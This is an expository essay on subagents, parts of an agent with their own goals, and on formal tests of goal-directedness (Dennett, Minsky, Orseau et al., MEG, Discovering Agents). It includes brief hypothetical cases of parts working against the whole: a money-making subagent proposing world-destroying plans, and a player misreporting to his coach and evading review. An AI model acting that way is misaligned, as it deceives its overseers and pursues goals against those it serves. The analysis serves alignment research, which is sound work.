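# When a Part of an Agent Is an Agent with Its Own Goals

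## The question and the ideas it needs

A subagent is a part of an agent that is itself an agent, with its own goal. Philosophers of mind have used the idea to explain how a person can think, by treating the mind as a collection of smaller, simpler agents. The idea also belongs to agent foundations, the study of what an agent is and how one can work while being part of the world it acts on. A part with its own goal may work against the agent that contains it, but most parts never do. Explaining why some parts do and others don't takes care, partly because almost anything counts as an agent if the definition is loose enough.

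Here are three examples of parts. A memory store keeps items and returns them on request, as a phone's address book does. A reward circuit, in an animal's brain or a learning machine, steers behaviour towards whatever has led to a certain signal in the past. In an animal, that signal normally comes with something useful, such as food. A football player is part of a team.

Each of the three can do something bad for the whole. If the address book returns the wrong number, its owner assumes a fault and doesn't look for a motive. The reward circuit can keep the animal pressing a lever that sets off the signal but brings no food. The circuit is working as it always did, but this is no longer good for the animal. The player, whose contract pays a bonus for every goal, can shoot from a hopeless angle while a teammate stands free in front of the net. The player knows what the team wanted, and can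 tell the coach afterwards that the teammate looked offside. If the coach starts reviewing the video, the player, unlike the address book, can look for a subtler way to keep taking the shots.

A *part*, or component, is any portion of a larger system that has its own inputs and outputs, so all three examples qualify. An *agent* is a system whose behaviour aims at outcomes. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) breaks this into four conditions, taken largely from earlier philosophical work: the system has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adjusts its actions to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. A *subagent* is a part that meets whichever test of agency one has chosen.

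A *policy* is the rule by which a system chooses its output, given what it has observed. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) write it as a function that takes the history (every input and output so far) and gives a probability for each possible next output. Everything with outputs has a policy in this sense, including the address book. A *utility function* gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Orseau and colleagues assign each history a number between 0 and 1, and rate a policy by the expected total of these numbers over time, with later ones counting for less.

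### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem covers

Talk of utility functions owes much of its authority to a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns someone with preferences among lotteries, where a lottery is any list of outcomes with a probability for each. The theorem assumes four things about those preferences:

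- The person can compare any two lotteries, and either prefers one or is indifferent.
- The preferences never run in a circle.
- If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportions, does not change which of the two the person prefers.

It follows that we can assign numbers to the outcomes so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected number, which is the average of its outcomes' numbers weighted by their probabilities. Only the zero point and the unit of the scale are arbitrary.

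Suppose a team captain prefers a win to a draw and a draw to a loss, and finds a guaranteed draw as good as a gamble with a 60% chance of a win and a 40% chance of a loss. If a loss is worth 0 and a win is worth 1, a draw must be worth 0.6. Late in a match the captain can attack, with a 50% chance of a win and a 50% chance of a loss, or defend, with an 80% chance of a draw and a 20% chance of a loss. Attacking is worth 0.5 and defending is worth 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, so a captain who satisfies the conditions attacks. The 0.6 describes only which gambles the captain would accept, not how much pleasure a draw gives compared with a win.

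The theorem is therefore about preferences, not the mechanisms that produce them. The captain may choose by instinct, without calculating expected utilities. A machine that looked up its choices in a table of answers could rank the same lotteries the same way, and it would have the same utility function. So a researcher who finds no calculation of utilities inside a part has not shown that the part lacks a utility function. Likewise, a quantity labeled "reward" inside the part need not be the utility function of anything. And before anyone can apply the theorem to the address book, someone has to say which lotteries the address book prefers, which is what is in doubt.

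### Why every behaviour fits some goal

It is tempting all the same to make this the test: a part is an agent if it has a utility function. The trouble is that everything passes. Take any part with a fixed policy π, write h for the history so far and a for the next output, and define

u(h, a) = 1 if a = π(h), and 0 otherwise.

The part scores 1 at every step, which is the highest possible score, so it maximises u. For a working address book, u gives the highest score to returning the number that belongs to the name, and for one with scrambled entries, to returning the scrambled number. Anyone who can write u down must already know the policy, so u is no help to them.

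No behaviour can contradict the trick function, because it counts the output itself as part of the outcome. Preferences can still violate the theorem's conditions when the outcomes are fixed in advance. For example, a captain who prefers a win to a draw, a draw to a loss and a loss to a win has no utility function over those three outcomes.

The test still fails if the outcomes are settled in advance. If a win, a draw and a loss all get the same number, whatever the captain does is optimal. Abel and colleagues trace this point to the early literature on inverse reinforcement learning, the attempt to infer what reward a system is pursuing from its behaviour. Stuart Russell and Andrew Ng observed there that a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with every possible behaviour. Abel and colleagues add that a rock can count as having the goal of rolling down a hill, or of convincing all observers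 that it is a rock.

Researchers get around the problem by adding a principle for choosing among the functions that fit, such as a preference for simple ones. Abel and colleagues regard any such principle as an arbitrary commitment of the observer, and conclude that whether a system meaningfully has a goal depends on the observer's frame of reference. They are right that the principle does not come from behaviour alone, but an observer who has chosen a principle cannot also choose the result, and some principles serve a purpose better than others. The obvious purpose is prediction, so the useful question about a part is whether ascribing a goal to it explains or predicts more than describing its mechanism does.

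### Dennett's stances

The philosopher Daniel Dennett built an account of minds on that question. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) considers someone playing chess against a computer who wants to predict its next move. From the *physical stance*, the player would work from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature, which is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. From the *design stance*, the player would follow the program and assume that each part of it does its job. By 1971 the best chess programs were too complex for even their designers to predict this way. The player can still take the *intentional stance*, which means treating the computer as a rational agent that wants to win and knows where the pieces are, and asking what its best move would be.

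Rocks and furniture are also a problem for this view. Dennett (1981) raises the problem himself in *True Believers*, using the lectern in his lecture room as an example. If we assume that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, we can correctly predict that it will stay put. Dennett replies that the prediction adds nothing, because everyone already knew what the lectern would do and made up the beliefs and desires to match. The same is true of a falling stone. Orseau and colleagues point out that if we say the stone "wants" to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a parabola, and Newton's laws give the parabola directly.

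For Dennett, an observer is free to choose whether to take up the intentional stance, but how well it then works is an objective fact. One could object that his account makes agency depend on the observer's ignorance, since a being who could do all the physics would never need the stance, and for that being there would be no agents. Dennett answers by imagining Martians who can do all the physics. They watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors and predict every movement of the broker's fingers, but they would still miss that countless other movements, by other people, would have had the same effect on the market.

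In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Jonathan Bennett (1993) wanted a stricter rule than this, one that would not attribute goals even to a thermostat, as Dennett was willing to do. His "unity condition" allows talk of goals only where it unites behaviours that no single mechanism covers. A sea creature might wave its tentacles and bring them to its mouth whenever it detects a trace of some chemical. If one stimulus and one movement account for everything it does, saying "it wants food" adds nothing. But if an animal gets food in many different ways, in response to many different sights and smells, its behaviours may have nothing in common except that they tend to bring it food. Saying that it wants food then adds to the explanation, because it unites those behaviours.

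This sorts the opening examples fairly well. One short rule covers everything the address book does. The footballer sprints, waits, passes, feints and argues with the referee. "Wants to score" explains this behaviour better than any list of stimuli and movements would. The reward circuit could be classified either way. It is like the tentacles if it produces one fixed response to one signal, but it looks more like the footballer if it keeps finding new ways to get the signal when old ones are blocked.

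The test does not require a part to plan, either. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, contained a policy network that could choose moves from the board position without searching ahead. Orseau and colleagues note that a mechanical description of this network would be mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short and quite informative about how it plays.

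### Minds made of simpler agents

If parts of a mind can have goals and beliefs, one might explain the whole mind by the goals and beliefs of its parts. The old worry about such explanations is that they rely on a homunculus, a little man in the head who looks at what the eyes deliver and decides what to do. He needs explaining as much as the person did, and putting a second little man inside his head doesn't help. Dennett's 1971 paper describes the problem as a loan of intelligence. A theorist who calls some event in the brain a "message" takes out such a loan by assuming that something can read it, and the theory has to repay the loan by explaining the reader.

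Dennett explains intelligence by dividing the mind into little men, then dividing each of them into stupider ones. In *Competition in the brain*, Dennett (2008) quotes his own account of this from thirty years before. A programmer divides a problem such as understanding English among evaluators, rememberers and overseers, then divides each of these among less clever workers, and continues until the workers only have to pick the larger of two numbers. A machine can then replace them, so no intelligence remains unexplained.

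By 2008 he thought he had stopped one step too early. The picture of a committee had suggested orderly cooperation, which suits computers, where every circuit gets electricity whether or not it has been useful. Neurons, he now believed, compete for energy and raw materials much as their single-celled ancestors did, and the winners are those that gain influence in their networks. He did not think this made them conscious, and he still called them good team players, unlike cancer cells. The essay briefly states his change of mind and offers no experiment in support. It is useful here because it separates two ideas that the earlier account had run together, by allowing that a part can be very stupid and still have something of its own to compete for.

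The classic statement that intelligence consists of unintelligent parts is *The Society of Mind* (1986) by Marvin Minsky, who developed its early ideas with Seymour Papert at MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory. In the *Prologue*, Minsky promises to show how to build a mind "from many little parts, each mindless by itself". His example in *The World of Blocks* is a child stacking blocks. The skill belongs to a part he calls Builder, which relies on other parts such as Find, Get, See and Grasp. At every step, the theorist has to check that none of these parts is intelligent, and replace any that must do something complicated with a group of simpler ones. Builder seems from outside to know how to make towers, but it contains only switches that turn one another on and off, and the knowledge lies in how they connect.

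Minsky's use of "agent" can mislead, because the book's *Glossary and Bibliography* defines it as any part or process of the mind simple enough to understand by itself, which is nearly the opposite of the sense given earlier. Minsky writes that a person's "grasping agents" want to keep hold of a teacup while the "thirst agents" want the person to drink. But if a rule such as "tighten the grip when the cup slips" covers everything the grasping parts do, they fail Bennett's condition, and "want" is only a convenient word.

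The word "society" can mislead in the same way. Singh (2003), in *Examining the Society of Mind*, warns against imagining a human community, because people are general-purpose and Minsky's agents are specialists. Minsky (2005), in *The Self*, a draft chapter of a later book, draws the same contrast between a company and a brain, since an employee can learn virtually any new job but most parts of a brain cannot. This is a large part of the difference between the footballer and the reward circuit. The footballer has an entire mind, and so can read a contract and guess what the coach will notice.

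### Three questions about a part

People who argue about subagents often go from the claim that a part of an agent has a goal straight to the fear that the part will act against the whole. Whether it will depends on at least three questions: whether the part is an agent, whether its goal differs from the whole's, and whether it can act on its own goal where the two differ.

A defender who wants only for the team to win is an agent, but has no goal at odds with the team's (leaving aside whether a team can have goals in its own right). A striker who earns a bonus for scoring does have such a goal, though it usually makes no difference because scoring also helps the team. On the substitutes' bench, the striker wants the bonus just as much but has no chance to act on it. An address book with wrong entries can do the team real harm by sending half the players to the wrong ground, but it isn't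 an agent. The problem can be fixed by correcting the entries, with no risk that the address book will try to get round the correction.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives a case in which all three answers are yes. An agent that wants to save the world decides that it needs money, and creates a subagent whose only goal is to make money. The subagent might then propose plans that look like ordinary money-making but would destroy the world to make even more. Making money began as a step towards saving the world, but the two goals conflict once the subagent pursues money without limit. The subagent does its damage through the plans that the larger agent accepts. If the larger agent let it answer only which of two savings accounts pays more interest, the subagent's goal would still differ, but it could do very little to pursue it.

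The three answers for the reward circuit depend on whether it finds new routes to its signal, how often the signal arrives without the food, and how much of the animal's behaviour it controls. None of the answers follows from the circuit's name.

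## Predicting a part's behaviour from a goal

By Dennett's standard, a system has a goal if ascribing one helps to predict what it does. This is hard to debate without specifying how much the goal helps, and compared with what. Orseau and colleagues compare describing a system as an agent with describing it as a *device*, which means giving a direct rule from inputs to outputs without mentioning a goal. The observer works out how well each kind of description would have predicted the system's actual outputs, then uses Bayes' rule to find the probability that the system is an agent.

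### Agents against devices

The observer starts with a record of the system's inputs and outputs and a list of candidate rules. Each rule assigns a probability to every possible output at each step. For each rule, the observer multiplies the probabilities it assigned to the outputs that occurred, which gives the probability of the whole record under that rule. The observer then takes a weighted average of these probabilities across the rules, using weights that are fixed in advance and add up to 1. This average is the device mixture, M_d.

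The agent mixture, M_g, is a similar average over candidate goals, each a utility function. To predict outputs from a goal, the observer must work out which outputs would serve it best, which takes a model of the environment and some planning. Because real agents make mistakes, the observer assumes that an agent picks a best output with probability 1 − ε and some other output with probability ε. Since ε is unknown, the observer averages over all its values from 0 to 1. This is inverse reinforcement learning, except that the result is a probability instead of a reward function.

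Before looking at the record, the observer gives "agent" and "device" a probability of one half each. Afterwards,

P(agent | record) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

Suppose a system has four possible outputs, and the observer gives each of four candidate goals a weight of 1/4. The system takes eight steps. Every step is the single best one for the same goal, and none is a best step for any other goal. Averaged over ε, the run has a probability of 1/9 under that goal. The observer at first gives a best step a probability of 1/2, then raises this to 2/3 after one success, 3/4 after two, and so on up to 8/9, and these eight numbers multiply to 1/9. The other goals add almost nothing, so the run's probability under the agent mixture is about 1/4 × 1/9 = 0.028.

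The device mixture depends on how repetitive the run is. In the version Orseau and colleagues used in their experiments, a rule links each *context* (what the system faces and its last move) to an output, and the observer learns about each context separately. In a new context, each output has a probability of 1/4. If all eight steps happen in new contexts, the device mixture is (1/4)^8, or about 0.000015, and the probability of "agent" is 0.9995. If the system makes the same move in the same context eight times, the observer soon expects it. The device mixture is then 1/4 × 2/5 × 3/6 × … × 8/11, or about 0.006, and the probability of "agent" falls to 0.82.

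Even 0.82 looks high for a system that made one movement in response to one stimulus, which was Bennett's example of something that needs no goal. The figure depends on how short the list of goals is. With 19 candidates, each would have a weight of only 1/19, and the same eight moves would favour "device". With eight new contexts, it would take more than 7,000 candidate goals for "device" to be favoured.

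The list of rules matters just as much. Suppose an address book returns the right number for eight different names. An observer who learns about each name separately would take it for an agent, because the goal "wants the caller to get through" predicts every answer and none of the rules does. If the observer adds the rule "return the number stored under the name", with the same weight and allowance for error as the goal, the two explanations tie. Orseau and colleagues treat the thermostat as a similarly close case, since "if it's too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple.

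Instead of choosing the lists by hand, one could include every rule that a computer can follow, weighting a rule whose program is ℓ bits long by 2^−ℓ so that shorter programs count for more. But a program that plans towards a goal is itself a rule from inputs to outputs, so this list of devices also contains all the computable agents, with a few extra bits for the planner. Orseau and colleagues suggest weights that also penalise computing time, because planning is slow. That creates the opposite problem, since the agent mixture is not penalised for its planning time and everything may start to look like an agent. They propose to compensate by penalising goals more heavily for their length. The observer chooses how heavily, and that choice can affect whether a borderline part is judged to be an agent.

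### Balloons on a grid

The experiments used a gridworld, a small map of square cells with walls and four coloured balloons. The experimenters moved a triangle around the map and asked whether a goal or a rule better described its path. The candidate goals were the four balloons. The candidate rules could use only the kind of cell in front of the triangle and the direction of its last move. That still allows about 10^14 rules, counting only those that always give the same move in the same context.

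The table gives the loss of each mixture, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the path. Lower is better, and a difference of 7 makes one description about a thousand times as probable as the other.

| Path | Device loss | Agent loss |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Following the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
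| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Heading for one balloon, then turning to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 |

Most of these results are what one would hope for. The slow route to the blue balloon still counts as the work of an agent, because few paths reach that balloon at all. The wall-follower is less clear. Orseau and colleagues argue that saying it "wants to avoid walls" loses its appeal once we notice the simple rule "when there is a wall in front, turn". That seems right, but avoiding walls wasn't one of the four goals, so the results don't test their argument.

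In the fifth run, the agent mixture allowed the part to switch goals at step t with probability 1/(t + 1). Without that allowance, the mixture's loss was 92.1, and "device" would have won easily. So an observer who assumes that a part has one fixed goal can mistake a part with two goals for a mechanism.

Both descriptions did badly on the random run. Giving every move a probability of 1/4 would have produced a loss of 138.6, lower than the loss for either description. The test still puts the probability of "device" at 0.92, because it compares only two kinds of explanation and one of them has to do better than the other.

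Simon McGregor, who helped devise this test, later helped prove that it can't work without some restrictions. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) shows that every deterministic policy is the uniquely best one for some combination of a goal and beliefs about the environment. For instance, we can always say that the system believes any departure from what it actually does would permanently ruin its chances. This is the same trick as the trick utility function, but applied to the beliefs. In the companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) doubt that behaviour could distinguish agents from non-agents even in principle.

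The theorem rules out a test that accepts any goal and any beliefs on equal terms. But McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot rate one attribution as more natural than another, and they suspect that the contrived beliefs would rarely if ever explain anything. The weights in the 2018 test provide such a rating. The test's results are relative to those weights, as the title *Agents and Devices: A Relative Definition of Agency* indicates.

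### How much a goal helps

The probability that a part is an agent usually approaches 0 or 1 as the record grows, so it is a poor measure of how agentic the part is. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes one called maximum entropy goal-directedness. It measures how much better one can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a certain utility function than by guessing at random. Because the comparison is with random guessing, a thermostat that always does the right thing gets the highest possible score, even though a short mechanical rule predicts it equally well.

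To get predictions out of a utility function U, the observer considers every level of success that a system could have at U, from the worst to the best. For each level, the observer takes the policy that achieves it with as much randomness as possible, which avoids assuming anything about the system beyond how well it does. (Entropy is the standard measure of randomness, hence the name.) When there is a single decision to make, these policies have the form

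π_β(d | s) = exp(β·U(d, s)) / Σ exp(β·U(d′, s)),

where s is what the system observes, d is the option in question, U(d, s) is its expected utility, and the sum runs over all the options d′. The number β says how strongly the system favours better options. At β = 0 it chooses at random, at a large positive β it nearly always takes the best option, and at a large negative β it nearly always takes the worst. The score of a policy π is

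MEG(π) = max over β of E[ log π_β(d | s) − log(1/n) ],

where n is the number of options and E is the average over what the system really observes and does. A system that makes several decisions gets the sum of these terms over all of them.

MacDermott and colleagues use the example of a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and moves one way or the other. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. With logarithms to base 2, a random guess about the mouse's move has an average log probability of −1. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the best prediction is certain and correct, with a log probability of 0, so the score is 0 − (−1) = 1 bit. A mouse that moves at random scores 0. If the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the best β gives that move a probability of 0.8, the average log probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 ≈ −0.72, and the score is about 0.28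 bits.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, because with a negative β the utility function predicts its behaviour as well as it predicts that of the mouse that always gets the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues point this out and note that one can make the score negative for any policy that does worse than chance, although for simplicity they don't. Anyone who applies the measure to parts should make these scores negative, because otherwise a part that does everything it can for the whole and a part that consistently sabotages it get the same score on the whole's utility function.

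Several other properties follow from the definition. Changing the zero or the unit of the utility function, both of which are arbitrary, doesn't change the score. The maximum score is log n for each decision, so a system that faces more decisions, or more options, can score higher. A system scores 0 on any utility function it can't affect.

Suppose a circuit can influence whether an animal gets food only through which lever the animal presses. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the circuit must then score at least as high on some utility function over levers as it does on any utility function over food. It will look as if it wants a certain lever pressed for its own sake. So a high score on an inner signal doesn't prove that a part's goals conflict with the whole's, because a part that faithfully served the whole through that signal would also score high.

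When the utility function is unknown, the observer lists the variables the system might care about and takes the highest score over all utility functions of those variables. The observer must leave out the system's own outputs, because otherwise every deterministic policy would get the maximum score from a utility function that rewards exactly what it does.

MacDermott and colleagues tried both versions in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid where the agent has to get from one top corner to the other without stepping on the cliff between them, and wind sometimes blows it upwards. They first mixed random moves into a good policy. With 10% random moves, the policy scored 2.4 on the true reward and 26.1 on the best utility function a small neural network could find. With 50%, the scores were 0.2 and 2.9, and with 80% both were close to zero.

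They then made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to four. The score of the optimal policy on the true reward fell from 37.8 with one square to 16.8 with three, and was 18.9 with four. Many policies succeed at an easy task, so success is weak evidence of trying. With the utility function unknown, the scores stayed between 32 and 36, because the policy always made for the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal described it better than the real one did. (For a single square, the network's 34.3 was below the 37.8 of the true reward. The search for a utility function can get stuck, so what it returns is only a lower bound.)

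The method also requires the observer to be able to run other policies in the same environment. The score can be misleadingly low if the observer leaves out the variable that the system's goal depends on. Two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves take them to different regions. A system can also get a high score if it does the right thing by accident and would keep doing the same thing if its actions stopped working.

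Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, raise the more basic objection that it is unclear whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. They conclude that a score measures how well a system fits the model someone chose for it, not an objective property of the system. Some of their counterexamples are weak. They argue that in a maze with no cheese, wandering about is as good a way to pursue cheese as any other, but the measure gives every mouse in that maze a score of 0, which seems right. The question of what exactly the mouse wants is a stronger objection. More experiments, such as offering the mouse cream cheese, can narrow down the answer, but only among goals that someone has thought of. This doesn't make the scores arbitrary, because how well a utility function predicts behaviour is a matter of fact once the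 observer has fixed the variables.

### Unknown goals and limited abilities

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, measure goal-directedness without naming a goal. They imagine two ways of producing a policy. The first picks a policy at random. The second picks a reward function at random and then takes a policy that is optimal, or nearly optimal, for it. A policy's goal-directedness is its probability under the second method divided by its probability under the first. Nobody can calculate this ratio directly for a large system, but a classifier trained on equal numbers of policies from both methods can estimate it. If the classifier gives a new policy a probability p of coming from the second method, the ratio is p/(1 − p), so p = 0.8 gives a ratio of 4. A stricter version uses *sparse* rewards, which are zero or nearly zero almost everywhere, on the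 grounds that a policy optimal for these has to look further ahead.

In small decision problems with ten states and four actions, the classifier performed best when given how often a policy stayed in the same state. Policies produced from rewards stayed put less often and tended to keep more options open. However, the classifiers couldn't distinguish sparse rewards from ordinary ones, and a larger test on a simulated taxi was inconclusive. Xu and Rivera also fine-tuned the language model LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems, with a training signal from either every token (a word or piece of a word) or one random token per passage. A classifier using the model's internal activity could identify which signal the model had received, even on a second set of problems. The experiment gives no evidence that training on fewer tokens makes a model pursue goals.

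Rajcic and Søgaard ran a simple test of this kind of approach. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then tried to tell from the weights which task each network had learned, and did no better than chance. Their networks only sorted data points into classes, so this isn't strong evidence about agents, but it illustrates their worry that different networks can realise the same goal in very different ways.

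All the measures so far have trouble with incompetence. A clumsy agent and an indifferent one may behave alike. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by testing a model's abilities first. Their score is

(actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance).

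In one task, a language model builds the tallest tower it can from two blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high, after measuring the blocks with an unreliable ruler as often as it likes. The model scores 0 if its towers are no taller on average than towers of two random blocks, which average 15 cm, and 1 if they are as tall as its measuring skill allows. If that skill would allow an average of 17 cm and its towers average 16 cm, it scores 0.5. A score below 0 would mean that it does worse than chance. Most of the models of early 2025 scored below 1, and they took fewer measurements when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Such a score is useful for a part of an agent because a part that is bad at its job needs a different remedy from one that could do the job and doesn't.

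Mistaken beliefs can hide a goal in the same way, and so can bad luck. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) notes that the best poker player at the table may still lose. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore looked inside the system. They had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move through gridworlds to a goal square, and trained probes, small classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the model's own position and the goal's, and the model's moves broadly fitted this map. An observer can then judge whether a move was sensible given the model's position on the map.

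The behavioural half of the study also included grids with a key but no door to open. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of these runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of them, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. A score for reaching the goal would not show this behaviour.

### Testing an inner part

Orseau and colleagues assume that the observer already has the inputs and outputs, which are obvious for a triangle on a grid. For a part of a brain or a network, the observer has to decide which signals enter the part and which leave it before there is any record to explain. This decision sets the part's boundary, which Abel and colleagues count among the choices that make up a frame of reference. Everything outside the boundary is the part's environment, and most of it is the rest of the agent.

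AlphaGo's policy network, for example, takes a board position and gives a probability for each possible move. It only reacts to the current position, as a device does, but the short description of it is still "it wants to win".

That description is hard to use. On a small grid, an observer can calculate the best move towards each balloon, but nobody can calculate the best move in most go positions. To predict the network's moves from its goal, the observer therefore needs another strong player to identify good moves. Someone who has the weights and a computer can run the network and get its exact output. The goal helps an observer anticipate the network without running it, even in positions that nobody has seen before. For example, if the network's stones are in danger, it will probably try to save them.

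That treats the network as a player in its own right. Inside AlphaGo, though, its outputs are suggestions to the search, and its environment consists of the search, the program's other components and the opponent. If the search started to ignore the suggestions, the network would still give the same outputs for the same positions, and "it wants to win" would describe them just as well. But the network could no longer affect the result, so its maximum entropy goal-directedness towards winning would drop to 0. The striker on the substitutes' bench would get a 0 for the same reason. The measure therefore doesn't distinguish a part that has no goal from one that has a goal but can't act on it.

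The measure requires running other policies in the part's place, which is easier with artificial networks than with most systems. An engineer can replace the policy network with a random one and let the rest of the program keep playing, but nobody can do this with a circuit in a living brain.

A part's behaviour is also harder to predict when its neighbours may adapt. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice racing for the same cheese. If one turns away, the other has to decide whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and its own best move depends on the answer. The measures above assume that the environment doesn't reason about the part. That is reasonable when the part's neighbours are fixed, as in a network after training, but doubtful when they learn from it or compete with it.

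In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) test a part's internal states as well as its outputs. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent can't see the full state of the world.) The observer tries to interpret each internal state as beliefs, expressed as probabilities for different states of a hidden world. The interpretation is consistent if every input changes the internal state so that the beliefs update according to Bayes' rule. If the outputs are also optimal for some goal given those beliefs, the part and the interpretation together count as an agent.

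The hidden world in the interpretation needn't resemble the part's real surroundings. A circuit connected only to other circuits could have states that work as beliefs about food. Even if the circuit had no outputs, there could be a consistent interpretation in which its states influence the hidden world. Biehl and Virgo point out that such "actions" exist only in the interpretation.

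## Whether a part adapts when its effects change

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. One of the paper's examples is a firm that sets its price to maximise profit. The firm would charge a different amount if it learned that customers had begun to care more about price. A rock lodged in a pipe is not an agent, even if its size is so well suited to stopping the water that it seems to be trying to, because it would not grow if the pipe were wider.

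Kenton and colleagues think that the test of Orseau and colleagues, which uses only the record of what a system did, could mistake the rock for an agent. This criticism is slightly unfair, because "stays where it is" predicts the record as well as "wants to block the pipe" does, and is just as short. But even a longer record wouldn't distinguish the rock from a plug that a plumber cut to fit, because their records would be the same. To tell them apart, someone has to change the pipe and see whether a different plug appears.

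### The mouse on the ice

Kenton and colleagues turn this into a procedure using causal models, which consist of variables joined by arrows. An arrow from A to B means that changing A can change B. In their main example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right (D). The floor is icy, so the mouse may slip and end up on the other side. Its position (X) determines whether it gets the cheese (U), which is worth 1 to it. The arrows run from D to X and from X to U.

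This model describes what happens in one run, but not why the mouse goes the way it does, so Kenton and colleagues add a *mechanism variable* for each of the three variables. It sets how that variable depends on its causes. The mechanism of X is the probability p that the mouse ends up on the side it chose, here 0.75. The mechanism of U is the probability q that the cheese is on the right, here 0.9. The mechanism of D is the mouse's policy. Arrows can also connect mechanisms. If the mouse changes its policy when someone changes q, there is an arrow from the mechanism of U to the mechanism of D.

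A mouse that chooses right gets the cheese if it lands on the right and the cheese is there, or if it slips to the left and the cheese is there instead. Its chance of success is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. Left becomes the better choice if the cheese is usually on the left, or if the ice is so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side it didn't choose.

| p (lands on the chosen side) | q (cheese on the right) | Choosing right succeeds | Choosing left succeeds |
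|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 70% | 30% |

Right is the better choice whenever p and q are both above one half or both below it. If p falls only to 0.6, going right still succeeds 58% of the time, so the mouse should keep going right. An experimenter who tried only small changes could therefore fail to detect an agent.

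The mouse must also be able to find out about the change. Kenton and colleagues imagine putting it on the ice repeatedly and letting it adjust its policy between runs. A change to a mechanism lasts through all the runs, so the mouse can learn from it. If the experimenter moves the cheese in only one run, after the mouse has settled on a policy, the mouse may not get the cheese, but its policy stays the same.

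### Goals and means

The mouse's policy responds to both the ice and the cheese, but only the cheese is its goal. An experimenter can show this by making the cheese independent of the mouse's position, for instance by handing it out at random. The mouse's policy then stops responding to the ice, because its position mattered only as a means of getting the cheese.

Kenton and colleagues call an arrow between two mechanisms *terminal* if it marks something that the system pursues for its own sake. Suppose that V is a variable the system may control and W is one it may value. The arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V is terminal if it passes two checks:

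- The mechanism of V still responds to the mechanism of W after the experimenter has removed all of W's further effects.
- The mechanism of V stops responding once the experimenter has removed all the effects of V.

The check on V's effects excludes things that respond for no purpose. A wooden door may stick more after the owner changes the heating, but it would stick just as much if sticking had no effect on anything.

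Terminal arrows could be used to tell whether the reward circuit pursues food or only its own signal, which a score for goal-directedness doesn't show. If food normally sets off the signal, a circuit that pursues the signal looks like one that pursues food. An experimenter can stop the food from setting off the signal, then move the food from one lever to another. If the circuit still steers the animal to the food, it has food as a goal. If it instead follows whatever now sets off the signal, food was only a means to the signal.

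To find all the arrows, the experimenter tests each pair of variables by changing one, holding everything else fixed, and seeing whether the other changes. The mouse's six variables give 30 tests, counting both directions, and the experimenter may need to repeat each test with the other variables held at different values. The experimenter then applies the two checks to every arrow between mechanisms. A variable is a *decision* if a terminal arrow runs into its mechanism, and a *utility* if a terminal arrow runs out of its mechanism. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. For the mouse, the only terminal arrow runs from the mechanism of U to the mechanism of D, so D is a decision, U is its utility and X is neither.

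Kenton and colleagues prove that this gives the right answer under five assumptions:

- Each agent's decisions and utilities form one connected group, separate from every other agent's.
- Agents respond to every change with an optimal policy.
- They always break ties in the same way.
- Only decisions have terminal arrows running into their mechanisms.
- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any way.

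The requirement that policies be optimal is the hardest to meet, because a real mouse that fails to respond may just be slow to learn. Similar assumptions are needed for experiments to find out *which* goal an agent has. Arghal and colleagues note that such experiments can identify the goal in principle if the agent maximises its utility perfectly and generalises perfectly to new environments, and if the observer can see everything and design the environments.

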